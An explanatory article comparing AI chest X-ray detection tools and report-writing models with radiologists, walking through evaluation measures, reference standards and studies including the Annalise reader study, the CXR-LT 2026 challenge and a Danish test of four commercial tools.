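# AI and radiologists on chest X-rays: from detecting single findings to writing full reports

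## What a chest X-ray report contains and how readers are compared

A chest X-ray is a flat picture of the heart, lungs and chest wall. A machine sends X-rays through the body, and a detector on the far side records how much gets through. *A Systematic Approach to Chest Radiographic Analysis* (Klein and Rosado-de-Christenson, 2019) describes the chest X-ray as typically the first imaging test for patients with chest pain, shortness of breath or a cough. Radiologists, doctors who specialise in reading medical images, write a report on the picture for the doctor who requested the X-ray.

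Two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) software now do parts of this work. A detection tool checks the image for a fixed list of findings, which are single observations such as fluid around the lung, and flags each one it detects, often with a mark on the image. A report-writing model writes the text of a report from the image. How either compares with a radiologist depends on which of the radiologist's tasks it is doing and on the study's design, which can favor the software or the radiologist.

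### What the picture shows and what it hides

Air lets most X-rays through and appears dark. Bone and metal stop them and appear white, with fluid and soft tissue in between. Everything along the path of a ray lands on the same point of the picture, so a rib, a blood vessel and a small tumour can overlap. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography* describes this as an inherent problem of the method, because ribs and collarbones can hide an abnormality in the lung or look like one.

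A standard examination has two views, one from back to front and one from the side, taken with the patient upright and breathing in fully. Patients too ill to stand often get a single view from a portable machine at the bedside, which tends to produce a poorer image. Klein and Rosado-de-Christenson teach a systematic reading that starts with image quality, because a shallow breath can look like lung disease. The reader then checks tubes and devices, the chest wall, the heart and the centre of the chest, the lungs, the airways and the lining around the lungs. The disappearance of a normal edge is sometimes the only sign of disease.

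Five findings recur in studies of AI. Airspace disease refers to the white patches that appear when fluid or infection fills the lung's air spaces, or when part of the lung collapses. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and a pneumothorax is air in the same place. A nodule is a small round spot in the lung that is often harmless but sometimes an early cancer. An enlarged heart, or cardiomegaly, takes up more than half the width of the chest.

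Computed tomography (CT) avoids the problem of overlap. The scanner takes X-ray measurements from all around the body, and a computer turns them into a stack of thin slices, so a nodule behind a rib appears separate from the rib. CT uses more radiation and costs more than a chest X-ray, and the radiologist has to read a few hundred slices instead of one or two images.

Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, measured how often abnormalities seen on CT are invisible on a chest X-ray. They compared 1,707 X-rays from a hospital in Ankara with CTs of the same patients done within 14 days, or within two days for findings that change fast. Of 3,573 abnormalities on the CTs, 44.6% were not visible on the X-rays. Nodules had the highest rate, with 588 of 783 (75%) invisible. That rate is partly due to the team counting all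 433 nodules under 6 mm as invisible, but 155 of the remaining 350 (44%) were also invisible.

### One patient, two outputs

Take an invented patient, a 76-year-old woman with heart failure. Two days ago her doctors put a drainage tube into the right side of her chest to let out fluid. They now order a new X-ray and ask whether the fluid is going down. A detection tool gives each item on its list a score between 0 and 1. Here is a possible output beside what a radiologist might write:

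| Detection tool | Radiologist's report | What the report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion: present (0.94) | Small effusion at the base of the right lung; it was moderate two days ago | Severity, and change since the last film |
| Enlarged heart: present (0.91). Airspace disease: present (0.72) | Enlarged heart with hazy shadowing in both lungs, most likely fluid from heart failure | A likely diagnosis that accounts for both findings |
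| Nodule: present (0.66) | 9 mm nodule in the left upper lung, partly behind the collarbone, new since last year | Location in words, size, and the fact that it is new |
| Pneumothorax: absent (0.04) | No pneumothorax around the drain | A relevant negative, because a drain can let air in |
| Not on the list | Tip of the drain at the right lung base | Position of a device |
| Not on the list | Recommend a chest CT for the nodule | Advice |

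The tool has made no mistake here. Her doctors would still not know whether the treatment is working, which was their question.

Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a report should include the relevant clinical information, describe the findings in proper terms, and note anything that limits the examination. It should answer any specific clinical question and, where possible, compare the images with earlier ones. Unless it is very short, it should end with an "impression" that gives a specific diagnosis, or a list of possible diagnoses if there isn't one, and any further tests that would settle the diagnosis. According to the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), a well-defined question and some clinical context in the request can improve the reading of complex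 cases, and may let the radiologist offer a few likely diagnoses instead of a textbook list.

Some of these parts carry more risk than others. The American College of Radiology lists a badly misplaced line or tube, along with pneumothorax, among the findings that may justify contacting the treating doctor at once. Such errors are fairly common. In a collection of 2.4 million chest X-ray examinations from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, 7.7% of the lines and tubes were in the wrong place. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) used that collection to train MAIRA-X, the report-writing model in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*.

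Free text also allows mistakes that a checklist does not. A report can put an effusion on the wrong side, call a growing nodule stable, or describe a change since an earlier film that the software never received. Researchers call the last of these a hallucination, meaning a statement that could not have come from the image supplied.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

For a single finding, readers are scored on sensitivity, the share of patients with the finding in whom they report it, and specificity, the share of patients without the finding in whom they do not report it. A doctor with a positive report wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of a reader's positive calls that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the finding is.

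Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a finding, and a reader has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The reader catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Half of the 180 flagged patients have the finding, so the positive predictive value is 50%. If only 10 of the 1,000 have the finding, the same reader catches 9 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. Then 9 of the 108 flagged patients have the finding, so the positive predictive value is about 8%.

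*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of software that sorts normal from abnormal films, gives reported rates of disease on chest X-rays of 1% to 20%. Any one finding will be rarer than disease in general, and when a finding is rare, most of a tool's alarms can be false. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues saw this when they tried two commercial detection tools on a set of X-rays with only 20 visible pneumothoraces. One tool found 12 of them, and 38% of its alarms were right. The other found 17, but only 4% of its alarms were right, which means roughly 400 were false. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few cases.

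False positives are an even bigger problem in health screening, where nearly everyone is well. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three AI tools with human first readers at detecting suspected lung cancer on screening films. All three tools had higher detection rates than the humans, but they produced between 65 and 147 false positives per 1,000 films, against 2 for the humans.

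Most tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the score separates patients with the finding from those without. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

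The AUC doesn't account for how common the finding is or specify a threshold, so a tool with an excellent AUC can still overwhelm a hospital with false alarms. It is also awkward to apply to radiologists. A radiologist who reports a finding only as present or absent has one sensitivity and one specificity, which make a single point on the plot. One way to compare the two is to check whether that point lies above or below the tool's curve.

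### Choices that can decide a comparison

All these measures need a reference standard, which is whatever the study counts as the truth. Some studies use the original radiologist's report, so that radiologist is always scored as correct. Others use a panel of experts who read the same X-ray, but the panel will miss most of the findings that are hard to see on it. When a study uses CT as the reference standard, those findings are counted, and measured sensitivity drops for radiologists and AI alike.

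Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kim and colleagues scored one algorithm against several reference standards. Its sensitivity was 69.6% when the reference relied on CT and 82.7% when it relied on what experts agreed they could see on the X-ray. The AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.84, and then to 0.87 when only clearly visible findings counted. Sensitivities from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same kind of reference.

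The Ankara team compromised by using CT to establish which findings were present, then counting only those they could also see on the X-ray. This method is prone to hindsight bias, because someone who knows from the CT where to look will see faint shadows that nobody would have reported from the X-ray alone. The authors therefore regard their sensitivity figures as conservative.

Requiring a CT also changes who is in the study. Doctors order CT scans for sicker patients and for those whose X-rays are unclear, so disease is more common and the cases are often harder. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,037 emergency patients who had an initial X-ray and a CT, and kept the 478 who met criteria such as fever or breathing trouble. Such a group is useful for testing tools on difficult films, but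 it gives a poor estimate of how many false alarms a tool would raise in a clinic where most people are healthy. Studies of consecutive patients, such as a Danish comparison of four commercial tools, give a better estimate.

Readers may also have different information about the patient. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the models received one frontal X-ray, with no medical history or earlier images. The team also excluded 19 patients whose original reports compared the film with a previous one. This made the test fairer to the software, but it left out comparison with earlier films, which radiologists do every day. Radiologists can be at a disadvantage in a reader study, an experiment in which they read a chosen set of images under test conditions, if the organisers withhold the history and earlier films they would normally open first.

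*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how earlier images help. An outside radiologist who could not see the earlier images picked out 47 X-rays whose reports seemed to have missed something important. The hospitals' own radiologists disagreed in 12 of these cases, three of them because the finding was already known and had not changed.

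### How often radiologists miss things

To grade whole reports, researchers often borrow RADPEER, a scale the American College of Radiology designed for peer review, in which a second radiologist reads the same images and scores the first one's interpretation. The *Radpeer Data Dictionary* defines 1 as agreement, 2 as an understandable miss, and 3 as a miss on something a radiologist should get right most of the time. The letter "a" marks a discrepancy that is unlikely to matter clinically, and "b" marks one that is likely to. For the invented patient, overlooking the nodule behind the collarbone might be a 2b, and overlooking a large pneumothorax a 3b.

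RADPEER records a disagreement between two people, either of whom may be wrong, and its scores are not very repeatable. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 specialist radiologists scored the same set of cases on a version of the scale that ran to 4. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Automated scoring, in which software compares a report's text with a reference report, avoids disagreement between judges but has its own problems.

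Estimates of how often radiologists err vary widely with the method used. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites the radiologist Leonard Berlin's averages for the whole field, which are 3–5% in day-to-day work and about 30% in studies that re-examined old images. For chest X-rays, the lowest recent figure comes from Topff and colleagues, who ran AI software over 25,104 routine films and their signed reports. The software flagged 5,289 mismatches, and after two rounds of human review 35 important misses remained, or 0.1% of all films. This figure is a minimum, because the method could only catch misses that the software had flagged, and the first reviewer spent about three seconds on each case. Two earlier studies that used AI to search films reported as normal found relevant misses in 2.4% and 11.3% of them.

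At the other end, three chest specialists gave the radiologists' reports in the study by Lim and colleagues a 3b in 13.9% of ratings, and a 2b or 3b in 30.3%. The patients were ill and in an emergency department, and a doctors' strike had added to the radiologists' workload for part of the period.

Sharma and colleagues probably offer the most useful comparison, because their reviewers judged human and AI reports side by side without knowing which was which. Nine radiologists took part, three per case, and the analysis covered 561 cases. Half of the original sample resembled the patients for whom the hospital meant to use the software, and the other half had more lines and tubes than usual. The reviewers found critical errors, which could affect the patient's care, in 3.0% of the radiologists' own reports, and wanted some change in about 15%. More than 80% of the errors they flagged were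 noticed by only one of the three reviewers. When the three most senior radiologists reviewed the critical errors again and decided by majority, the critical error rate fell from 3.0% to 1.2% for human reports and from 4.6% to 3.1% for AI reports.

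## A detection tool covering over 100 findings, compared with radiologists

In the early 2020s, most chest X-ray software covered a short list of findings. *Machine Learning Augmented Interpretation of Chest X-rays* (Ahmad, Milne and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 46 studies, from January 2020 to September 2022, of software that could detect more than two findings. The most common list had 14 findings, because many developers used a public dataset with 14 labels. Software that matched a radiologist on those 14 would still miss much of what a chest X-ray can show. Two studies from those years tested software on far longer lists and provided the strongest early evidence that it could compete with people on more than a few chosen findings.

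### The Annalise study

Annalise CXR, a commercial tool from the Australian company Annalise.ai, which now sells its products as Harrison.ai, covered the longest list of findings. For *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues trained the tool on 821,681 images from Australia, Europe and the United States. They tested it on 2,568 cases from patients aged 16 or over, including inpatients, outpatients and emergency patients. The test set was enriched, meaning it contained more disease than a hospital would see in an ordinary run of patients.

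Twenty radiologists read cases with and without the tool's help, three months apart so that they would not remember the films. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) later reused the test set in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* and described its reference standard. Three specialist chest radiologists from a pool of seven labelled each case independently. For the 2023 paper, a chest radiologist and an intensive care doctor assessed the position of lines and tubes, and they could also consult the patient's earlier and later images, the original report and any CT report.

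Seah and colleagues calculated an AUC for each finding, then averaged over the findings:

| Reader | Average AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 0.713 | 0.645–0.785 |
| Radiologists with the tool | 0.808 | 0.763–0.839 |
| Tool alone | 0.957 | 0.954–0.959 |

The tool was significantly more accurate than the unaided radiologists on 117 of the 124 findings it could predict. It was non-inferior on the other seven, here meaning that the confidence interval ruled out an AUC 0.05 or more below the radiologists'.

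The study compared radiologists with and without the tool's help on 127 findings. With help, their accuracy rose significantly on 102 findings and fell on none, but they still scored well below the tool on its own.

### A 72-finding algorithm and five trainees

A year earlier, *Comparison of Chest Radiograph Interpretations by Artificial Intelligence Algorithm vs Radiology Residents* (Wu, Wong and colleagues, 2020) compared an IBM algorithm with third-year radiology residents. The team searched the literature and over 200,000 reports for everything a radiologist might note on a frontal chest X-ray, and arrived at 72 findings. These included diseases, devices, misplaced tubes and image faults, such as those caused by the patient moving.

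The test set had 1,998 films. Three qualified radiologists labelled every one independently and then settled their disagreements by video call, which took more than 400 hours over nine months. Each of the five trainees read about 400 films and ticked findings on a form that listed all 72.

Wu and colleagues scored performance on each film as well as on each finding, which few studies did. If a film has four findings and the reader reports three of them plus one that isn't there, the sensitivity and positive predictive value for that film are both 75%. Averaged over all films, sensitivity was 71.6% for the algorithm and 72.0% for the trainees, a difference that chance could easily explain. The algorithm made fewer false calls, with a positive predictive value of 73.0% compared with 68.2% for the trainees.

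The algorithm and the trainees had similar averages but different strengths. The algorithm was better at detecting plainly visible abnormalities such as an enlarged heart, while the trainees were better at detecting subtle ones, including nodules, masses and misplaced lines and tubes. The researchers proposed that software could draft a preliminary reading of the common findings and leave a senior doctor to catch the rest. They acknowledged that their study had only five trainees and too few examples of the less common findings to test the algorithm on them properly.

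### Why a long list is still a detection task

A tool with 124 entries would fill in more rows of the table for the invented heart-failure patient, but each entry would still be a separate score for a separate question, and none would show whether the fluid had gone down since the last film. Jones, Buchlak and colleagues (2021), in *Chest radiographs and machine learning*, a review that shares several authors with the Annalise study, acknowledged that such algorithms do not take the patient's history into account. The trainees in the IBM comparison were in much the same position as the software, because they filled in a form with 72 questions about each film instead of writing a report.

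Scores for single findings also do not show how often a reader gets a whole film right. Suppose 100 films each show the same four findings, and a tool misses each finding on 10 of them. Its sensitivity is 90% for every finding, whichever films the misses fall on. If they all fall on the same 10 films, the tool finds everything on the other 90, but if each falls on a different film, it finds everything on only 60. The per-film figures from Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring this. On an average film, both the algorithm and the trainees missed more than a quarter of the findings. The figures still do not give the number of films read without an error.

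An average can also hide poor performance on some findings. An AUC of 0.98 on 114 findings and 0.70 on the other ten would give an average of 0.957, the same as Annalise's. Seah and colleagues' results for separate findings partly address this concern because the tool did at least about as well as the radiologists on all of them. But a tool can match radiologists on a finding they often miss and still perform poorly.

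The IBM algorithm's average AUC on the test films also depends on how the average is calculated. The plain average was 0.772, and a weighted average was 0.865. The plain average counts rare and common findings equally, so weaker results on rare findings pull it down. On the team's earlier test data, the AUC was 0.985 for pacemakers, which had 12,109 examples in the whole dataset, and 0.603 for calcified lymph nodes, which had 346. Rare findings do not always score low. The AUC was 0.942 for signs of past bone-cutting surgery, but the dataset had only 76 examples of these, and the team set aside about a fifth for testing, so the figure depends on about 15 films.

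Dividing a list of findings more finely can change the average even when the readers stay the same. *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model on radiologist detection accuracy* describes a similar reader study on head CT scans. Without the tool, radiologists had an average AUC of 0.73 over 22 broad findings, but 0.68 over 189 narrower ones. With the tool, the averages were 0.79 and 0.72.

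### Rare findings in the CXR-LT challenge

Newer models still do much worse on uncommon findings. The best recent evidence comes from CXR-LT, a series of competitions on chest X-ray labels that range from common to very rare. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the third round, which closed in February 2026. The teams trained their models on 142,928 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, using labels taken from the written reports. The organisers tested the models for 30 labels on 1,400 X-rays whose labels radiologists had reviewed.

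Teams were ranked by average precision, a stricter measure than AUC when a finding is rare. To calculate it, one sorts the films from the highest model score to the lowest. At each film that has the finding, one notes the share of films up to that point that have it, and average precision is the average of those shares. Suppose only one of the 1,400 films has a finding, and the model ranks it tenth. The model's AUC for that finding is 0.994, because it ranked the film above 1,390 of the other 1,399, but its average precision is only 0.1, because a doctor working down the list would meet nine false alarms first.

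The winning model had an average AUC of 0.926 but an average precision of only 0.585. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification*, the winning team's own account, point out that the ranking weights every label equally, so a team could not win on the common ones alone. Average precision by how often a label occurs was as follows:

| Labels | Winner | Second place | Next four teams |
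|---|---|---|---|
| Normal film | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.780–0.852 |
| Common (over 10% of films) | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.568–0.695 |
| Medium (1–10%) | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.281–0.429 |
| Rare (0.1–1%) | 0.468 | 0.455 | 0.157–0.435 |
| Very rare (under 0.1%) | 0.826 | 0.328 | 0.038–0.381 |

The winner's 0.826 on very rare labels, an apparent exception, is based on only a handful of films. On one of those labels, hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together around the lung), the winner scored a perfect 1.000 and the other five teams scored between 0.003 and 0.167. If the test set held a single case, the winner ranked that film first and the next best team ranked it sixth. Such scores could easily reverse with another set of films.

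Some of the weak results were for important findings. No team scored above 0.129 for masses, which can be cancers. For pneumothorax, which was very rare in this collection, scores ranged from 0.013 to 0.689. The winner's overall score fell from 0.585 to 0.529 when the organisers made small changes to the test images, resizing and shifting them and adding noise to about half.

Part of the drop in scores from common to rare labels comes from how the score is calculated. A model that ranked films at random would score about 0.2 on a label present in 20% of films and 0.005 on one present in 0.5%, so 0.468 on rare labels is far better than chance. The challenge didn't test radiologists, who might do poorly on the same labels. Most entrants were university teams, whose models may be weaker than the best commercial tools.

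Even a model that ranks cases well needs a threshold for deciding which are positive. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, explain that the organisers counted any score above 0.5 as positive. At that threshold, the winner's sensitivity averaged only 30% over the 30 labels, though a lower threshold would have caught more cases.

A second task tested six findings that the teams had no training labels for. The winner's average precision was 0.432. It scored 0.878 on scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, but 71% of the test films showed scoliosis, so random ranking would have scored about 0.71. It scored 0.023 on lung infarction, which had three cases.

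### How much weight the Annalise result can bear

The Annalise study has several strengths. Its list of findings covered most of what radiologists look for on a chest X-ray, and with 20 readers, a few weak ones are unlikely to have produced the result. The gap between 0.713 and 0.957 is also far too large to be due to chance. Few studies of the period attempted anything similar. Only 14 of the 46 that Ahmad and colleagues reviewed compared software with doctors at all.

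*Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model* (Jones, Danaher and colleagues, 2021) followed radiologists who used the tool in their daily work. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the radiologists agreed completely with the tool in 86.5% of cases. Its output led them to significantly change the report in 3.1% of cases and the patient's treatment plan in 1.4%. These figures measure the tool's influence, not whether the changes were improvements.

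Because the test set was enriched, the study doesn't show how far small error rates on 124 findings would add up among ordinary patients. The Danish comparison of commercial tools, which included a version of Annalise, is better suited to that question. The readers were also taking part in an experiment, so their decisions had no effect on patients. Seah and several co-authors worked for Annalise.ai, as did many of the people who wrote the follow-up studies and the review by Ahmad and colleagues. That review found that few developers had tested their software on data from a new setting, and that nobody had run a randomised trial.

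Tang and colleagues, themselves mostly company staff, also noted that an AUC for badly placed tubes calculated on the whole set includes the films with no tube, which are easy to get right. Annalise detected the presence of lines and tubes with an AUC above 0.99, but when the team looked only at films that had the device, the AUC for judging its position was between 0.86 and 0.91. The team also warned that software can do well on pneumothorax by recognising the drain that doctors have already put in to treat it, and then do worse on patients who have no drain yet.

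Gipson, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, tested a version of the Annalise tool under conditions closer to practice, although Seah was again an author. For 1,404 injured patients at a Melbourne hospital, they compared the tool's results with the radiologists' original reports, using the report of a CT done within 24 hours as the reference standard. Of seven findings, the tool agreed with CT better on pneumothorax and partial lung collapse, the radiologists did better on fractures of the collarbone, upper arm and shoulder blade, and the other two showed no significant difference. The tool found 19 shoulder-blade fractures with 64 false alarms, while the radiologists found 15 with 5 false alarms. Gipson and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have had clinical details or other X-rays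 that helped them with fractures.

The pneumothorax results also show how AUC can exaggerate a tool's lead. The tool's AUC was 0.926, but at the threshold in use it found only 39% of the pneumothoraces, compared with 33% for the radiologists. Both had a specificity above 99%. When a reader answers only yes or no, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which was 0.66 for these radiologists. The tool's yes-or-no answers would score 0.70 by the same method, so almost all of its apparent lead came from its finely graded scores. People grade their confidence much more coarsely than software does, so some of the gap in the 2021 study may have the same cause.

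## Four commercial tools on 2,040 consecutive Danish patients

Plesner, Müller and colleagues published *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease* in *Radiology* in September 2023. They ran four products on the chest X-rays of 2,040 adults and compared the output with the reports the hospitals' radiologists had written at the time. Unlike the Annalise reader study, this test used ordinary patients and ordinary reports.

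### Patients, products and reference standard

The X-rays came from consecutive patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in January 2020, so nobody picked them for being easy or hard to read. The patients' median age was 72. Of the 2,040 patients, 669 (32.8%) had at least one of the three findings studied: 393 had airspace disease, 365 had a pleural effusion and 78 had a pneumothorax.

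Two chest radiologists labelled each X-ray independently, and a third decided where they disagreed. They could open all of the patient's earlier and later images, which makes this reference standard stricter than a panel reading of the X-ray alone, but weaker than a same-day CT for every patient. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), 72 radiologists wrote the original reports. They were doing their normal work and did not know that anyone would score the reports.

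The team invited seven vendors, and four agreed to take part. Companies with doubts about their own product had a reason to decline, so the four may be better than the market as a whole. The charts in the paper label them A to D, but Awesome Capital's *AI Not Ready to Replace Radiologists Interpreting Chest X-Rays* (2023), a repost of a MedPage Today news article, lists their overall results by name. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity:

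| Product and vendor | Airspace disease | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annalise Enterprise CXR 2.2 (Annalise.ai) | 72%, 86% | 90%, 98% | 95%, 83% |
| SmartUrgences 1.24 (Milvue), high-sensitivity setting | 91%, 62% | 73%, 99% | 78%, 92% |
| ChestEye 2.6 (Oxipit) | 80%, 76% | 78%, 98% | 68%, 97% |
| AI-Rad Companion 10 (Siemens Healthineers) | 79%, 72% | 71%, 98% | 80%, 92% |

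Plesner and colleagues report sensitivity ranges of 72–91% for airspace disease, 63–90% for pneumothorax and 62–95% for effusion. The 63% and 62% minimums are lower than any sensitivity in the table, so they must come from SmartUrgences on its other setting, which has lower sensitivity but fewer false alarms.

No product was best on every finding. Annalise caught the most effusions but also raised the most false alarms for them. For airspace disease, it caught the fewest cases and raised the fewest false alarms. Louis Plesner, the lead researcher, said in Healio's *AI tools result in more false-positive findings on chest X-rays vs. radiologists* (2023) that this variation surprised the team, and that a hospital should test a tool on its own patients before using it. The versions in the table are now at least three years old, so the figures are a poor guide to the companies' current products.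 Danish government grants paid for the study. Plesner declared a relationship with Siemens Healthineers.

### Similar misses, more false alarms

The tools and the radiologists missed findings at similar rates, but the tools generally reported more findings in patients who did not have them. According to Healio, the radiologists wrongly reported airspace disease in 11.6% of patients without it, and the tools did so in 13.7% to 36.9%. For effusion, the radiologists' rate was 4.2%, and three of the four tools had rates between 7.7% and 16.4%. For pneumothorax, the radiologists' rate was 0.2% and the tools' rates were 1.1% to 2.4%, except for SmartUrgences on its stricter setting, which had a rate of 0.4%.

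Because 1,962 of the patients had no pneumothorax, a false-positive rate of 2.4% amounts to about 47 false alarms in a group with only 78 real cases. The radiologists raised about four. This is why the positive predictive value for pneumothorax was 96% for the radiologists and, in RSNA's figures, between 56% and 86% for the tools.

For airspace disease, RSNA gives the tools a positive predictive value of 40–50%, and Healio gives 37–55%. The wider range fits the results by product. SmartUrgences found about 358 of the 393 real cases and raised about 608 false alarms, so 37% of its positive calls were right. Plesner said in the press release that the software reported airspace disease where there was none five or six times out of ten. That is the share of positive calls that were wrong, not the share of healthy patients who were flagged.

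Negative results were much more reliable than positive ones. Negative predictive values, the shares of negative calls that were correct, ran from 92% to 100%. These values were high partly because some findings were rare. Declaring every patient clear of pneumothorax without looking at the films would have been right 96% of the time. Doing the same for airspace disease would have been right 81% of the time, so the tools were adding information there. The Danish group later studied whether software could report normal films automatically.

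Sensitivity also depended heavily on how obvious the finding was. It was 81–100% for larger findings, 33–61% for vague airspace disease, and 9–94% for small effusions and pneumothoraces, depending on the tool and the finding. Plesner and colleagues expected radiologists to do worse on subtle findings too.

### Films with several findings

The result with the most bearing on full reports comes from sorting the films by how much else was on them. For each target finding, the team took the patients who did not have it, counted the other findings on their films, and calculated specificity separately for the simple films and the crowded ones:

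| Findings on the film | No airspace disease | No pneumothorax | No pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 85–96% (772 films) | 99–100% (814 films) | 95–100% (812 films) |
| Four or more | 27–69% (421 films) | 96–99% (600 films) | 65–92% (353 films) |

Every tool raised more false alarms for airspace disease on the crowded films than on the simple ones, although there were far fewer crowded films without the disease. The best specificity on those crowded films was 69%, which means about 130 false alarms on 421 films. The worst specificity on the simple films was 85%, which means about 116 false alarms on 772. The least specific tool on the crowded films flagged airspace disease on nearly three-quarters of those that had none.

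X-rays with many findings were common in these hospitals. Of the 1,962 patients without a pneumothorax, nearly the whole group, 31% had four or more findings. The hypothetical heart-failure patient, with four findings and a drain, would be one of them. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings* reports the researchers' caution that patients outside hospital are younger and have fewer findings, so the tools might do better there.

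Radiologists also seem to have found films with four or more findings harder. The chart in the press release includes their reports, and according to its caption, the lowest specificities were in that group. Their false-positive rate for airspace disease was 11.6% over all films, or about 190 false positives. Even if all of these had been on films with four or more findings, the radiologists' specificity there would have been about 55%. The weakest tool's specificity on those films was 27%, so it did worse than the radiologists however their errors were distributed. The best tool, at 69%, may have come close to them.

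The number of findings may not fully explain the lower specificity. Patients with many findings are sicker, and sicker patients are more likely to have a bedside film, which is taken from front to back. Most of the tools also had lower specificity on front-to-back films. A hospital estimating how many false alarms to expect can ignore the distinction, since the two factors tend to occur in the same patients, but a developer trying to reduce false alarms would need to know which factor to work on.

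### Scars, skin folds and missing history

Many other conditions can look like airspace disease on a chest X-ray. In one of the team's examples, a 71-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, all four tools flagged scarring in both lungs as airspace disease. In a 78-year-old man who had just had a catheter put into a large vein, all four flagged a skin fold as a pneumothorax, presumably because both can appear as a thin line running down the side of the chest. In a 72-year-old man, all four flagged an effusion where the angle between lung and diaphragm had long been rounded off, and a CT confirmed that there was no fluid. The team chose these examples because the radiologists' reports were right in each case.

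Old scars and old rounding look the same from one year to the next, so a radiologist can recognize them in seconds by checking an earlier film. The radiologists had those films, the side view where there was one, and the patient's history, while the tools received a single frontal image. Plesner told Healio that this gave the radiologists "a large advantage" and guessed that software with the same information would probably match them, though he called this pure speculation. According to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*, the Danish group pointed out in later work on normal films that a tool without such input reflects the mix of diseases in its training data and has no background on the patient in question. In 2023 Plesner said that no product could yet combine image, history and earlier films. Developers have since begun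 to work on this. The MAIRA-X model from the Mayo Clinic study, for example, uses earlier films.

The comparison was the right one for a hospital deciding whether software could report films on its own, because the software would replace a radiologist who has the patient's history and earlier films. It is much weaker evidence that radiologists are better at interpreting the image itself. The reference standard may also have widened the gap between radiologists and software a little, since the panel looked at earlier images too and would tend to agree with a reader who had seen them.

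However, missing information can't easily explain all of the false alarms, since recognising a skin fold doesn't require knowing the patient's history. The manufacturers' thresholds also contributed. A stricter threshold would have removed some false alarms but missed more cases. On its stricter setting, SmartUrgences had few false alarms for pneumothorax but found only 63% of the cases, compared with 73% on its more sensitive setting.

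A smaller study from Rome suggests that the gap persists with inexperienced radiologists. Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, gave 500 films to a product from the Korean company Lunit and to two radiologists with less than a year's experience, who could also use a side view if there was one. Across all findings, the software had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 63.9%. The two radiologists had sensitivities of 80.6% and 82.9%, and specificities of 93.2% and 95.5%. The software's specificity was low even though the reference standard probably favoured it, since the senior radiologist who set that standard could see the software's output.

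In the Rome study, false alarms also added up across the list of findings. The software's specificity was lowest for nodules, at 82.8%, and above 95% for most findings. Multiplying the specificities for the nine findings that occurred gives a 63% chance of no false alarm on a film, if the errors are independent. This is nearly the same as the 63.9% the researchers measured. A tool that checks for 124 findings would need far higher specificity on each one to do as well.

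The two young radiologists read the films again three months later with the software's help. Their sensitivity rose to about 99%, while their specificity fell to 87.8% and 89.5%. Giuliani and colleagues found that the radiologists had accepted some of the software's false alarms without questioning them.

### Two comparisons against CT in 2026

Later tests against CT reproduce some of the Danish results and contradict others. In the Ankara study, Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues measured the sensitivity of two unnamed commercial tools only on the 55.4% of abnormalities visible on the X-ray. The study included no human readers.

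The two tools differed as much as the Danish ones had. The first found 76% of the visible fractures and the second only 28%. For nodules the figures were 71% and 50%, and for effusions 84% and 61%, but the second tool had higher specificity on both. The tools did not differ significantly on airspace disease, with sensitivities of 63% and 65%. The nodule figures depend heavily on the reference standard. The first tool's 139 correct detections are 71% of the visible nodules, but only 40% of the 350 nodules that measured 6 mm or more on CT.

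The tools again performed worse on bedside films. Specificity for airspace disease was about 95% for both tools on standard films, but on bedside films it fell to 82% for the first and 86% for the second. The second tool's sensitivity for effusions dropped from 72% to 45%, while the first tool's barely changed. Intensive care units rely mainly on bedside films, so a hospital that looks only at overall averages could buy a tool that does badly on its sickest patients.

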